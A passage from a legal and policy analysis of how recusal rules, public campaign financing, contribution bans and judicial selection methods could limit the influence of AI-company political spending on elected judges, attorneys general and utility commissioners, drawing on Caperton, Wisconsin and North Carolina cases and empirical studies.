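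Clinger and Yablon (2023), in *Judicial Recusal in Wisconsin and Beyond*, found no later case in which a state or federal court held that campaign money made a judge's participation unconstitutional. Litigants still file recusal motions on this ground, and Brian Hagedorn, a conservative justice in Wisconsin, has complained that they use these motions as a weapon. Roberts was right that the test is vague, but its result is easy to predict in practice because courts almost always reject these claims.

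Justice Susan Crawford of the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the test to herself in November 2025, in *Wis. Business Leaders for Democracy v. Wis. Elections Comm'n* (2025). A group of congressmen had asked her to withdraw from a dispute over the state's congressional districts, partly because the Democratic Party of Wisconsin had given her campaign $11.7 million. Crawford refused because the plaintiffs sued months after her election, the party was not a litigant, and its money was a small fraction of what both sides spent and similar to what the Republican Party gave her opponent.

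Crawford's last reason is debatable. The party's money was about a tenth of all spending in the race, but Kennedy also compared a donor's money with the total given to the candidate's own campaign, and by that measure the party's share was certainly larger. Her first two reasons are stronger. They would also protect most judges who benefit from AI companies' money from having to step aside, because a company can expect to be in court often without knowing which case will come next, and the groups that spend the money are rarely parties.

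### The model rule and the states' rules

States can require judges to step aside in cases where the Constitution does not. The American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, publishes a model code of judicial conduct that most states use as a starting point. Under Rule 2.11 of the code, a judge must step aside if a party, its lawyer or the lawyer's firm gave the judge's campaign more than a set amount within a set number of years. The rule leaves both numbers for each state to choose. The parties can agree to let the judge stay if the judge discloses the reason for disqualification.

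Rule 2.11 still had those blanks in January 2025, when *Recommendations to Amend Rule 2.11 of the ABA Model Code* (Beyer and Roth, 2025) proposed changes on behalf of Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for stricter judicial ethics.

The states that have set a limit chose very different ones:

- Utah adopted a limit of only $50 in 2010, according to Miller and Curry (2013), in *The Effect of Per Se Recusal Rules*.
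- California disqualifies a trial judge who took more than $1,500 from a party or its lawyer for an election in the last six years or for an upcoming one.
- Under the Georgia Code of Judicial Conduct's *Ga. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.11*, judges must step aside if a donor gave more than the legal maximum in the current or previous election cycle. If the donor gave less, there is a presumption that the judge may stay.
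- Alabama had a $4,000 trigger but repealed it, the Center for American Progress reported in 2014.

Georgia's limit will rarely apply, because most donors who obey the law give less than the maximum. All these rules count only gifts to the judge's campaign, so a company could spend $1 million on independent advertisements without reaching even Utah's limit. In principle, a judge must still step aside whenever people could reasonably question the judge's impartiality. But few states explain when contributions meet that standard, and even fewer mention independent spending, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group at New York University.

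Edelstein and Benesh (2024), in *Recusal as Remedy*, sorted the conduct codes of 22 states with contested supreme court elections into three groups, as they stood in 2020:

| What the code says about campaign contributions | States |
|---|---|
| They can be a reason to step aside | Arkansas, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, New Mexico, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Washington |
| Nothing specific | Alabama, Idaho, Illinois, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, North Carolina, Oregon, Texas, West Virginia |
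| They can never be the only reason | Nevada, Ohio, Wisconsin |

The middle group includes Kentucky, where the attorney general is suing Character.AI; Texas, which has its own AI law; and North Carolina, whose elected justices hear appeals over data centres' electricity rates. A litigant in these states who objects to a judge's donors has to rely on the general standard or on *Caperton*.

### Wisconsin's rule and Elon Musk's money

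Two of the groups that Wisconsin's rule protects proposed it: the Wisconsin Realtors Association and the state's main business lobby, Wisconsin Manufacturers and Commerce. The state Supreme Court adopted their proposal word for word in 2010, according to Wisconsin Watch (2025), a nonprofit newsroom. In 2007 and 2008 the lobby had spent about $2.2 million to help elect Annette Ziegler to the court and $1.8 million to help elect Michael Gableman, and both justices were in the four-to-three majority.

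Under Wisconsin's rule, neither a lawful contribution nor independent spending can by itself require a judge to withdraw, even if the money came from a party to the case. The state's high court rejected petitions that would have made withdrawal automatic at $1,000 or $10,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Big Contributions Alone Don't Require Recusal, Wis. High Court Says*. In April 2026 a retired judge told Wisconsin Public Radio that even $100 million from a party would not by itself require a judge to withdraw.

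The majority argued that automatic disqualification would suggest that any contribution damages a judge's integrity. It was also concerned that the seven-member court could split evenly if one justice withdrew, because nobody replaces a Wisconsin justice who withdraws.

The 2025 race between the liberal Crawford and the conservative Brad Schimel cost $114.2 million, a national record for a judicial election. That figure excludes a $30.3 million effort by Elon Musk to hand out checks to conservative voters. Musk runs Tesla, which sued Wisconsin in January 2025 because state law stops carmakers from owning dealerships. The suit was before a trial court when Musk spent the money and could have reached the Supreme Court. Schimel lost in April by about ten percentage points.

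If Schimel had won and Tesla's case had reached him, Musk's money alone would not have required him to step aside under Wisconsin's rule, and he alone would have ruled on any request that he do so. The American Bar Association's model rule would have covered only gifts to his campaign, so Musk's independent spending would not have counted. Musk's gifts to the Republican Party would have raised a harder question, because Wisconsin parties can pass unlimited sums to candidates.

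The state would have had a serious argument under *Caperton*. Like Blankenship, Musk ran a company with a pending case and spent heavily on the election. The $30.3 million alone was 21 percent of the combined total, and groups he funded spent millions more on the race itself. But Blankenship outspent all of Benjamin's other supporters combined, while Musk was one of several very large donors. Clinger and Yablon found that the largest backer of each winner in Wisconsin's 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023 races supplied 15 to 20 percent of all spending, and that none of those justices withdrew from cases in which these backers had an interest.

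Tesla's case was also further from the Supreme Court than Massey's, and Tesla wanted permission to sell cars rather than relief from a $50 million judgment. A narrow win for Schimel would have strengthened the argument that Musk put him on the court. I think a recusal motion would have been stronger than any since 2009 but could still have failed. *Caperton* would have provided much weaker support for recusal in a later suit involving xAI, Musk's AI company, if nobody had expected that suit at the time of the election.

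Because Schimel lost, the question is whether Crawford could hear Tesla's case after criticising Musk by name during the campaign. The state's rules do not treat spending against a judge as a reason to withdraw. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that a defendant who repeatedly insulted a judge should have a different judge for his contempt trial, but it has never applied this reasoning to election spending.

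Wisconsin's justices discussed the problem in June 2026 while hearing a petition from retired judges for stricter recusal rules. Hagedorn said that a labour union had spent just under $40,000 campaigning against him and more than $400,000 supporting Chief Justice Jill Karofsky, and that both justices had sat on the union's case. Redman (2026) reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court to have committee study recusal rules* that the court sent the issue to a committee, so the 2010 rule stayed in force.

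The retired judges had asked for a committee, and in *Petitioners' Response to Comments from Interested Persons* (2026) they listed problems it would have to solve, including whether new rules should cover old contributions, how hard a judge must look for the source of money, and what happens if too few justices remain to decide a case. Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Wisconsin's conservatives wrote the lenient rule and rejected a stricter one in 2017, but they have since demanded that liberal justices withdraw from redistricting cases.

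### Attorneys general

*Caperton* has no equivalent for an attorney general deciding whether to sue a donor. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) that the strict neutrality it expects of judges does not apply to officials who act like prosecutors, though it suggested that a personal financial interest could raise constitutional problems. The usual reason for the difference is that a prosecutor takes a side and a neutral judge then checks the result. That reasoning fails when the attorney general declines to sue, because no judge sees the case.

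Attorneys general must follow conflict-of-interest rules. Professional rules generally bar lawyers from a matter if a personal interest is likely to limit their work for the client. State ethics laws usually bar officials from acting on matters in which they or their families have a financial interest. A lawful campaign contribution doesn't normally count as such an interest, because it goes to the campaign and not to the official personally.

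Courts can remove an elected prosecutor from a case when the prosecutor's political activity creates an obvious conflict. In July 2022 a Georgia judge barred Fani Willis, the district attorney of Fulton County, from investigating Burt Jones, a state senator running for lieutenant governor. Willis had hosted a fundraiser for Jones's opponent. The judge could act because Jones was a target of the investigation and could complain. A company that an attorney general quietly decides not to pursue has no reason to complain, and the people it may have harmed usually don't know about the decision.

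An attorney general can hire outside lawyers for a case, as Kathy Jennings's office did in its review of OpenAI. They add expertise and make an unjustified decision harder to hide, but the conflict remains if the attorney general still makes the final decision. A deputy who works for the attorney general isn't independent either. To get the same protection as recusal, a state would need to give the whole decision to someone the attorney general cannot dismiss, such as a retired judge, and publish that person's reasons.

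Applying the *Caperton* factors to the Statehouse Fund's spending on Jennings is a useful exercise, even though the case does not govern attorneys general:

| Factor | West Virginia, 2004 | Wisconsin, 2025, if Schimel had won | Delaware, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's stake | Ran a company that owed $50 million | Ran a company that was suing the state | Advocacy group with no known matter before Jennings |
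| Size of support | Three times what the candidate's committee spent | At least 21 percent of all money in the race | Slightly more than the candidate's own campaign had |
| Effect on the election | Candidate won by 6.6 points | Unknown, because he lost | Candidate won the primary by 47.5 points |
| Timing | Between the verdict and the appeal | While a trial court had the case | About ten months after the OpenAI review ended |

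The spending in Delaware is comparable to Blankenship's only in size. The Statehouse Fund supplied about 40 percent of the money in the primary, but Jennings would have won easily without it. OpenAI's competitors have a general interest in how she oversees the company, but no pending case.

The result would be different if a company had paid for the same advertisements while Jennings was deciding whether to approve its restructuring, because the donor would have a direct stake and the timing would be as bad as Blankenship's. Kennedy's reasoning still would not fit exactly. He worried that one side in a lawsuit had chosen the judge without the other side's consent. In a charity review, the attorney general represents the public and negotiates with the company, so a better test is whether the attorney general has a reason to go easy on the company. States could cover that situation by amending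 their conflict rules for lawyers to include campaign support.

### Utility commissioners

Commissioners who decide a dispute between particular parties have to give them a fair hearing. Kennedy's opinion in *Caperton* refers to the risk of bias in a "judge or decisionmaker", a phrase he took from a 1975 case about a state medical board. In 1973 the Court stopped a board of optometrists from judging their competitors because the members stood to gain business. An elected commissioner could therefore face a *Caperton* claim.

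The claim would be strongest in a dispute over one company's contract or power line. Courts have often treated setting general rates as closer to making laws, and they give officials more freedom there. Commissioners are also allowed to have strong opinions. Clinger and Yablon explain that the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that members of the Federal Trade Commission could judge a case about a practice they had already called illegal, because their minds were not "irrevocably closed". Georgia's new commissioners can therefore rule on power bills even though they campaigned against high bills.

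If the developer in the hypothetical case had spent its $2 million supporting Ruth Alder while its power-line application was before the commission, and that had been most of the money in her race, households would have a good argument that she should step aside. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had applied a year after the election.

Courts have also set a high bar for making commissioners step aside. In *County of Dane v. Public Service Commission* (2022), opponents of a Wisconsin power line wanted to question a former commissioner about his personal contacts with the companies building it, and the state Supreme Court ruled against them. The case did not involve campaign money, because Wisconsin's governor appoints the commissioners. Justice Hagedorn agreed with the result and called the constitutional standard "extraordinarily high".

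In Arizona nobody could have made a *Caperton* argument in time, because the utility's parent company did not admit its spending until after the rate case.

### Whether strict rules change donors' behaviour

Edelstein and Benesh tested whether donors give less where recusal rules are stricter. They compared the money candidates raised in 219 state supreme court races from 2010 to 2020, adjusting for factors such as how competitive the race was and whether the ballot showed parties. Candidates in states whose codes do not mention contributions raised 75 percent less than candidates in Nevada, Ohio and Wisconsin, which rule out recusal for contributions alone. In states that treat contributions as a possible reason to step aside, candidates raised 68 percent less.

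Lawyers' contributions fell somewhat more, by 78 and 75 percent. Recusal rules had no clear effect on gifts from ideological groups. This fits the idea that lawyers, who appear in court regularly, care about access to particular judges, while ideological groups care about the general direction of the law. Much AI money comes from ideological groups.

These results are weak evidence that a strict rule deters donors, because the drop was at least as large in states with no specific rule as in states with strict ones. Edelstein and Benesh conclude that donors respond mainly to a guarantee that their money won't remove a judge from a case. But only three states offer that guarantee, and two of them, Ohio and Wisconsin, have expensive and closely fought elections for other reasons. Georgia was the only state in the sample that changed category, so the study mostly compares different states. It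 also leaves out independent spending, which donors might use instead if a rule discouraged direct gifts.

Miller and Curry studied only Alabama, where the law required judges to step aside from a donor's case if the donation passed a fixed amount. They found that several kinds of donor made fewer large donations under this law. Edelstein and Benesh note that nobody ever enforced it. Donors may have feared it anyway, or something else may explain the drop.

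Neither study measured whether judges decided cases differently. In an experiment that Edelstein and Benesh describe, the political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira gave people a story modelled on *Caperton*. Recusal moderately improved people's opinion of the court but did not fully restore it. Recusal probably has a smaller effect outside an experiment, because most voters never hear about it.

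### Who decides, and who gains when a judge leaves

As of 2016, supreme court justices in 35 states ruled on requests for their own recusal, according to a Brennan Center count that Wisconsin Watch cites. In the other 15 states, including Michigan, someone else decided. Letting justices judge themselves is hard to defend, because a justice who has been influenced without noticing it will sincerely refuse to step aside. Berry and Adelstein (2024), in *Court Rules to Regulate Judicial Elections*, propose independent review and a rule requiring litigants to disclose their spending. Douglas Keith of the Brennan Center told Wisconsin Watch that he knew of no state that required this disclosure.

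Disclosure by litigants would help most with AI money, since a judge may not know who paid for a nonprofit's advertisements. But only the parties to a case would have to disclose, so an AI company that wants a certain precedent but is not a party would not have to reveal anything.

Recusal also gives donors a new way to influence a case. Suppose a company has won in a lower court and expects to lose the appeal by four votes to three. If its campaign spending makes one of the four step aside, the company will probably win, because a three-to-three split normally leaves the lower court's ruling in place. The justice could return a contribution from the company but couldn't cancel advertisements bought by an outside group. Spending to force a recusal could therefore affect the outcome far more than spending to win a justice's vote, since the follow-up study's figures suggest that a ten-point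 rise in business money changes one justice's vote by less than one percentage point.

A state can reduce this risk by letting only the other side object to a party's spending, and by not counting money spent against a judge. But a judge may still go easy on a company that could pay for an opponent's campaign. States can also appoint a replacement whenever a justice withdraws, so that the withdrawal doesn't leave the court evenly split. Wisconsin's retired judges proposed this in 2017, with appeal court judges filling in, but it would have required an amendment to the state constitution. In West Virginia, a justice whose own impartiality was in dispute chose the replacement, which states should not allow.

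## Replacing private money with public financing

A recusal rule takes effect only after donors have helped to elect someone. Public financing is meant to make those donors unnecessary. The state pays for most of a campaign, and in return the candidate takes only small private donations and accepts a spending limit. The best-studied programme for judges is North Carolina's. The legislature created it in 2002, candidates for the state's two appeal courts first used it in 2004, and the legislature repealed it in 2013.

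### How the North Carolina programme worked

The Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Right to Life v. Leake*, a federal appeals court ruling from 2008, sets out what a supreme court candidate had to do in 2006:

1. Collect "qualifying" gifts from at least 350 registered voters, worth between $37,140 and $74,280 in total, to prove that the candidate had some public support.
2. Promise to spend no more than those gifts plus the state's money.
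3. Receive $216,650 from the state, if the candidate had an opponent in the general election. Nobody got a grant for the primary.
4. Receive more if an opponent who had stayed out of the programme, together with outside groups on that side, went above $216,650. The state paid a dollar for every dollar over the line, up to $433,300.

A candidate with exactly 350 donors needed an average of $106 from each to reach the minimum, and no donor could give a publicly financed candidate more than $500. According to Hunter (2015), in *Do Nonpartisan, Publicly Financed Judicial Elections Enhance Relative Judicial Independence?*, the limit was $4,000 before the law, and candidates who stayed out of public financing could still accept up to $1,000 per donor.

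The programme got much of its money from a compulsory $50 annual fee on the state's lawyers and a $3 option on the state tax form, and it cost $4 million for the 2013–14 election (Sturgis, in *Institute Index*). Lawyers helped to pay for judges' campaigns with or without the programme, but a fee that every lawyer pays gives a judge no reason to be grateful to any one of them.

### Take-up and the fall in lawyers' share

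Hunter's yearly figures show that 39 of the 63 candidates in general elections from 2004 to 2010, or 62 percent, qualified for public money. In the first three elections 31 of 41 qualified, but in 2010 only 8 of 22 did, and another five tried and failed. Hunter's table gives the total number of candidates as 65, but the yearly figures add up to 63. Sturgis puts participation at 80 percent. The difference probably comes from who counts as a possible participant, since excluding the 16 candidates who never applied or had no opponent raises Hunter's figure to 83 percent.

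In 2002, the last election under the old system, 73 percent of the money that judicial candidates raised from outside their families came from lawyers, interest groups' committees and political committees. For the dozen candidates who took part in public financing in 2004, the share was 14 percent. Sturgis and Hunter both give these figures, which compare all candidates in 2002 with only the participants in 2004. Hunter warns that the change in gift limits makes the figures hard to compare.

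However, Kotch (2014) wrote in *With public financing's demise, special-interest money pours into NC court races* that lobbyists and lawyers were still the main source of money for supreme court campaigns while the programme existed. Both accounts could be right if the 14 percent figure counts the state's grant as money raised. For example, a candidate with a $200,000 grant and $60,000 in private gifts, $40,000 of it from lawyers, would get about 15 percent of the total from lawyers, although lawyers gave two-thirds of the private money. If so, the programme mainly made private gifts a smaller part of each campaign's money and did not drive lawyers away.

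### Did the justices vote differently?

In *Does Public Financing Affect Judicial Behavior?*, the political scientists Hazelton, Montgomery and Nyhan tested whether North Carolina's justices treated donors differently once the justices no longer needed the donors' money. They studied lawyers, not businesses, and counted a lawyer as a donor if he or she had given the justice at least $100 in the eight years before the case.

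Six justices served both before and after the law. Two of them, the Democrat Sarah Parker and the Republican Robert Edmunds, later took public money, and the other four, all Republicans, never did. The study covers 492 votes by these six justices in 125 cases that divided the court from 1997 to 2009. Comparing the same justices over time removes fixed differences between them, such as party, and comparing the two groups removes changes that affected everyone, such as a different mix of cases.

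The table adds up the study's regression estimates to show how much more likely a justice was to vote for a side if its lawyer was a donor, in percentage points:

| | 1997–2002 | 2003–2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two justices who joined | +42 | +3 | −39 |
| Four justices who did not | −25 | −4 | +21 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −60 |

The last figure is the study's main result. Relative to their colleagues, the justices who joined became about 60 percentage points less likely to side with a donor. That effect is very large, and there are several reasons not to take its size literally.

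About a third of it comes from the justices who did not join. Before the law they voted against their own donors more often than chance would suggest, and afterwards they no longer did. No theory of campaign money predicts this, so it probably reflects small numbers. The two justices who joined heard only eight cases involving a donor before the law and nine after it. When the plaintiff's lawyer was a donor, they voted for the plaintiff 80 percent of the time before 2003 and 20 percent afterwards, which would fit four votes out of five and one out of five.

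With votes grouped by case, the standard error is 23.7 points, so the plausible range runs from about 14 points to more than 100. When Hazelton and colleagues grouped the votes by justice, which matters more with only six justices, the chance of such a result without any real effect was 7 percent. That is above the usual 5 percent cutoff, though the paper describes the result as significant in every version.

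The result held when Hazelton and colleagues changed the definition of a donor or dropped the justices who retired, with estimates between 58 and 81 points. But they found no change in how the justices treated lawyers whose firms had given at least $1,000. They expected individual gifts to matter more than a firm's, though a justice who wanted to keep donors would presumably care about both one lawyer's $100 and a firm's $1,000.

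The study also counts the programme's effect from 2003, although candidates first ran with public money in 2004 and Edmunds did not do so until 2008. This assumes that both justices already expected to join. The same law took party labels off the ballot from 2004, which could have affected the two groups differently.

One flaw may make the study understate the programme's effect. Three of the four justices who did not join never ran again, two by choice and one because of the retirement age. If judges in a final term pay less attention to donors, as the lame-duck research suggests, those three were also partly free of donor influence, which would narrow the measured difference between participants and non-participants.

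The study is modest evidence that judges favour donors partly because they expect to need them again. It supports the direction of the lame-duck findings but can't improve the estimate of their size, and the 60-point figure isn't suitable for calculations about an AI case.

### A judge's more sceptical verdict

Robert Hunter, who served on both of North Carolina's appeal courts, concluded in his article that the reforms had "only marginally achieved" their goals of reducing the influence of outside money, raising public interest and making judges more independent. But he called them, on balance, a successful experiment in judicial independence. Most candidates used the public financing programme, which gave rivals similar amounts of money.

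As evidence of independence, Hunter notes that all four elected supreme court justices who sought another term under the new system kept their seats, compared with two of four from 1994 to 2002. Eight races are too few to support a strong conclusion, and justices can also keep their seats by pleasing powerful people.

His evidence of failure is stronger. The average share of voters who skipped even the most popular statewide judicial race rose from 5 percent in 1992 to 2002 to 23 percent in 2004 to 2012. The increase probably came from the removal of party labels rather than from public financing, because a single vote for a party's whole list no longer counted for its judges and the races moved to the bottom of a long ballot. A state could adopt public financing without removing party labels.

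The public financing was also too weak to counter outside money. In 2012, incumbent justice Paul Newby and his challenger, Sam Ervin, together received $480,020 in public money. A new super PAC then spent an estimated $2.9 million on advertisements for Newby, while outside groups spent about $300,000 for Ervin. Newby won with 51.9 percent of the vote.

Hazelton and colleagues measured something different from Hunter, so both can be right. The programme may have made justices less attentive to lawyers who gave them a few hundred dollars, yet left them exposed to groups that could spend millions. AI companies and their allies are more like those groups than like the lawyers.

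### What the courts allow

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that the government may pay for campaigns and attach a spending limit to the money, as long as candidates are free to refuse it. Opponents of North Carolina's program therefore challenged the extra payments. Russell Duke, who had run against Parker for chief justice without public money, sued along with two political committees. They argued that they spent less than they wanted to because their spending would bring the other side more money.

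The Fourth Circuit rejected this in May 2008. It reasoned that nobody had stopped Duke or the committees from spending, and that the payments would produce "more, not less, speech". It also found that the programme did not force anyone to join, since a supreme court candidate could get at most $649,950 from the state. The court upheld a rule that barred candidates outside the programme from accepting some gifts in the last 21 days of a race, when the state would have no time to respond.

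In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club's Freedom Club PAC v. Bennett* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court took the opposite view of extra payments, by five votes to four. Arizona gave publicly funded candidates more money as their privately funded opponents and outside groups spent more. The majority held that this heavily burdened the speech of those opponents and groups without a good enough reason. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, made much the same argument as the Fourth Circuit had.

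A state may therefore offer a fixed grant, but it may not raise the grant in response to an outside group's spending. Under *Citizens United*, it also cannot cap that spending.

### When a grant meets a $500,000 campaign

Suppose a candidate joins a public financing programme on North Carolina's 2006 terms, collects the maximum in qualifying gifts and receives the grant, which gives the candidate $290,930 to spend. The opponent does not join and raises the same amount. An AI company's allies then spend $500,000 on advertisements for the opponent, about what the Statehouse Fund spent in Delaware.

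| | Publicly funded candidate | Opponent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant, no outside campaign | $290,930 | $290,930 |
| Outside campaign, extra payments allowed (before 2011) | $724,230 | $790,930 |
| Outside campaign, extra payments banned (now) | $290,930 | $790,930 |

Under the old rule the candidate would have received the full $433,300 in extra money and stayed almost level. Under current law the other side has 2.7 times as much.

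A state could respond by giving every qualifying candidate a bigger grant in advance, but this is expensive because the state has to pay in every race, not just those that attract outside groups. An extra $500,000 for each of the eight candidates who qualified in 2006 would have cost $4 million, as much as the whole programme later cost for 2013–14.

The spending limit can also make a participant, who owes nothing to direct donors, rely more heavily on a single outside group. If the group supported a participant instead, it would supply 63 percent of the money on that side. If the same candidate had raised $478,887 privately, the average in Kang and Shepherd's follow-up study, the group's share would be 51 percent.

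Still, a candidate who is heavily outspent can run a close race. Newby's side had close to ten times as much outside money as Ervin's and won by only 3.8 points. Advertising probably matters most when voters know nothing about a candidate, and a grant pays for ads that introduce the candidate. A grant is less help to a sitting judge who worries that an angry company will fund a challenger.

The old system did not always work either. In 2006 a group backed by Democrats spent more than $250,000 on advertisements for judicial candidates including Robin Hudson. Her opponent, Ann Marie Calabria, asked for extra money, but the state elections board refused. Hudson won with 50.1 percent.

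### Programmes that exist now

Wisconsin, New Mexico and West Virginia copied North Carolina's programme for judges. Only New Mexico's survives.

Wisconsin repealed its version in 2011. West Virginia created its programme in 2010 to restore confidence after the *Caperton* case (Smith, *West Virginia Campaign Finance Pilot Program*, 2018). Candidates for its highest court collected between $35,000 and $50,000 in gifts of up to $100, and the state then topped them up to $525,000 (*West Virginia Statutes § 3-12-11*). That fixed sum would have roughly matched the outside campaign in the example, but it was about a sixth of what Don Blankenship spent in 2004. The West Virginia Legislature's *Senate Bill 643* (2026) ended the programme on 30 June 2026 and moves any unspent money into the state's general budget.

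| State and office | $5 gifts needed in 2026 | Spending limit, primary and general election together |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona attorney general | 2,500 | $739,358 |
| Arizona Corporation Commission | 1,500 | $369,590 |
| New Mexico Court of Appeals | 1,364 | Set by formula |
| New Mexico district judge | 100 to 400 | Set by formula |

New Mexico's programme also covers its supreme court, which had no seat on the list for 2026. Including district judges is valuable because a lawsuit against an AI company would normally start before one. The New Mexico Secretary of State's *New Mexico Public Financing Guide for the 2026 Election Cycle* (2025) says that judicial candidates may not ask for the $5 gifts in person, so that nobody feels pressured by a judge. The programme excludes retention elections.

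Arizona's programme is the most relevant to AI disputes because it covers both the attorney general and the commission that sets electricity rates. The Citizens Clean Elections Commission's *2025-2026 Participating Candidate Expenditure & Contribution Limits* (2025) also lets participants accept early gifts of up to $220 from individuals. They must refuse money from companies and political committees. An attorney general in this programme could not accept anything like the $5 million that the Republican association's fund gave Brenna Bird in Iowa, though the fund could still spend the same amount independently.

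Candidates for the utility commission have used public money for years, following the utility-funded campaigns of the mid-2010s. KJZZ's *GOP Arizona Corporation Commission candidate faces loss of $370,000 from Clean Elections* (2026) reports that the two Republican incumbents and two Democrats took it in 2026. They did not need to ask the utility or a data-centre developer for a contribution. But a candidate with a $369,590 grant would be heavily outspent if the utility spent as it did in 2014, when its parent company gave more than $10 million to political groups.

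The programme also creates problems. Ralph Heap, who beat one of those incumbents in the Republican primary, had not signed a required statement that his campaign's financial reports were accurate, so by late July the state had paid him nothing. He could not raise large gifts unless he left the programme, and the commission that runs it twice refused to let him leave, News From The States reported. Its director also found a suspicious pattern in the $5 gifts reported by three campaigns, which had deposited lump sums shortly before applying for funds. Campaigns have an obvious temptation to fake these gifts, because 1,500 of them total only $7,500 and qualify a campaign for nearly $370,000.

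Connecticut offers grants to candidates for attorney general, and Florida matches small gifts that its residents give to candidates for the office. Matching small gifts avoids the problem identified in the 2011 ruling because the payment doesn't depend on what an opponent spends.

These programmes need continuing political support, and donors can campaign against them. North Carolina's governor proposed ending the state's programme in a 2013 budget drawn up with the help of Art Pope, a Republican donor who had partly funded the groups that backed Newby. Two former governors, one from each party, protested. The legislature also raised the limit on gifts to judicial candidates from $1,000 to $5,000, Kotch reported. Hudson raised about $81,000 from individuals in 2006, when she had public financing. By mid-2014, running for re-election without it, she had raised $415,000.

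### Bans on gifts from regulated companies

A cheaper approach is to stop companies from giving to the officials who regulate them. Courts accept contribution limits more readily than spending limits. The Fourth Circuit explained that a contribution limit only has to be "closely drawn" to serve an important public interest, such as preventing corruption. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld the ban on contributions by federal contractors.

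The federal rule for investment advisers is a good model because it penalizes the company rather than the official. State treasurers and other elected officials often help choose who manages public pension funds. The rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, bars an adviser that gives to such an official from being paid for two years for managing that government's money. It also covers gifts by the firm's senior managers and the staff who seek government clients, though they may give up to $350 per election to a candidate they can vote for and $150 to others. An adviser that earns $1 million a year from a pension fund could lose $2 million over a $500 gift, so firms check their employees' donations carefully.

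This penalty would transfer well to some AI disputes. A state could refuse a special electricity contract or a computing contract to any company that had recently given to the officials who approve it. The penalty would work badly for enforcement, because a company that wants an attorney general to leave it alone has no payment to lose. A state would need an ordinary fine for those cases, and would have to decide which companies the ban covers. An attorney general can sue almost any business, so a ban on everyone the office might investigate would reach nearly every company in the state. A ban covering only companies with a pending application or investigation would be easier to defend in court, but it would miss gifts made a few months before the application or investigation began.

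Van Orden's study of utilities and Fouirnaies and Fowler's study of insurers differ on whether such bans change decisions, and neither covers AI companies or attorneys general.

A ban on direct gifts would have stopped hardly any of the AI money traced so far, because companies gave to the attorneys general associations and the Statehouse Fund bought its own advertisements. The adviser rule forbids advisers from making a gift through someone else that they couldn't make directly, but this is hard to prove when an association mixes many donors' money. States have more power over what candidates accept. A state like Iowa, where the Republican association's fund gave money straight to a candidate, could bar candidates from accepting gifts from any group that takes money from companies with business before the office. But the fund could then buy advertisements itself, and no state can prevent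 that.

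## Choosing between election, appointment and a single term

A state cannot cap what an outside group spends on a race, but it can change how officials get and keep their jobs. The most useful question about each method is whom the official must please next, because those people are best placed to bias the official's decisions.

### Whom each official must please next

The main alternative to election is appointment by a governor or legislature, usually for a fixed term, after which the same politicians decide whether to reappoint. In many states, a merit commission first screens applicants and gives the governor a short list. Judges chosen this way usually face a retention election later. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2007), in *Professionals or Politicians*, counted sixteen states that filled their highest courts this way. Thirteen held nonpartisan elections, nine held partisan ones, and in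 twelve the governor or legislature appointed the justices.

| How the official keeps the job | Whom the official must please next | How a company could use money |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan election | Voters, donors and the party | Give to the campaign, the party or an outside group |
| Nonpartisan election | Voters and donors | Give to the campaign or an outside group |
| Retention election | Voters, if anyone campaigns for a "no" vote | Pay for a "no" campaign, or threaten to |
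| Reappointment by the governor | The governor | Support the governor's campaign |
| Reappointment by the legislature | Legislative leaders | Support legislators' campaigns |
| One long term | Nobody for this office, but perhaps a future employer | Help choose the official, or offer work afterwards |

Judges are least likely to be voted out in retention elections. In ten states between 1964 and 1998, only 52 of 4,588 judges lost one, about 1 percent. The risk is higher when a ruling angers voters and someone pays for a campaign reminding them of it. In 2010 Iowa's voters removed three supreme court justices at once after the court allowed same-sex marriage.

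### Judges who depend on a governor or legislature

Appointment frees a judge from campaign donors, but a judge who wants another term has to keep the politicians who grant it happy. Shepherd (2009), in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, tested whether this affects rulings, using more than 28,000 state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998. Shepherd looked at civil cases with a government body on one side and compared each group of justices with those who face only retention elections:

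| How justices keep their seats | Extra votes for the government side | Same figure for justices in their last term before mandatory retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointment by the governor | +6 points | +4 points, could be chance |
| Reappointment by the legislature | +9 points | +11 points |
| Partisan election | +3 points, could be chance | 0 |
| Nonpartisan election | +1 point, could be chance | +3 points, could be chance |

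The 6-point figure narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. When the government side was part of the executive branch, the figures were 7 points for governors and 8 for legislatures, and both were significant at that level. The executive branch here includes attorneys general and state agencies, so this category would cover a state's lawsuit against a chatbot company or a utility commission defending its ruling on a data centre.

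Shepherd concluded that the effect disappears when judges can no longer be reappointed. The evidence for this is thin. The estimate for governors fell only from 6 points to 4, and the lower figure comes from about a tenth as many votes, so its plausible range is roughly −7 to +15. For legislatures the effect did not fall, which Shepherd attributed to loyalty, though legislators may also choose judges who tend to side with the state.

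The timing of votes is better evidence of bias. Justices who needed a governor's approval became about 1.6 percentage points more likely to side with the government with each year closer to reappointment. They would therefore be about 8 points more likely to do so one year before the decision than six years before it. The rise was about 1 point a year where legislatures reappoint and half a point in partisan elections. Shepherd acknowledged that some states may have laws that defer more to the governor, or governors who make better decisions, but neither would explain why votes change as reappointment approaches.

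These effects are about as large as those of campaign money. Going by Kang and Shepherd's two studies of lame-duck justices, bias from business money adds roughly 2 to 8 percentage points to the average justice's chance of voting for a business. A state that replaces elections with reappointment may therefore exchange one bias for another of similar size.

The direction would often change, though. If Kathy Jennings had objected to OpenAI's restructuring and the company had sued, the Delaware judge would have needed the governor's nomination for another twelve-year term, and the governor later supported Jennings in her primary. Shepherd's results suggest the judge would have leaned toward Jennings, although they come from supreme courts, not trial judges. But a governor who had taken AI money might want the company to win, and the data don't show how much a governor cared about any particular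 case.

### How elected and appointed judges work

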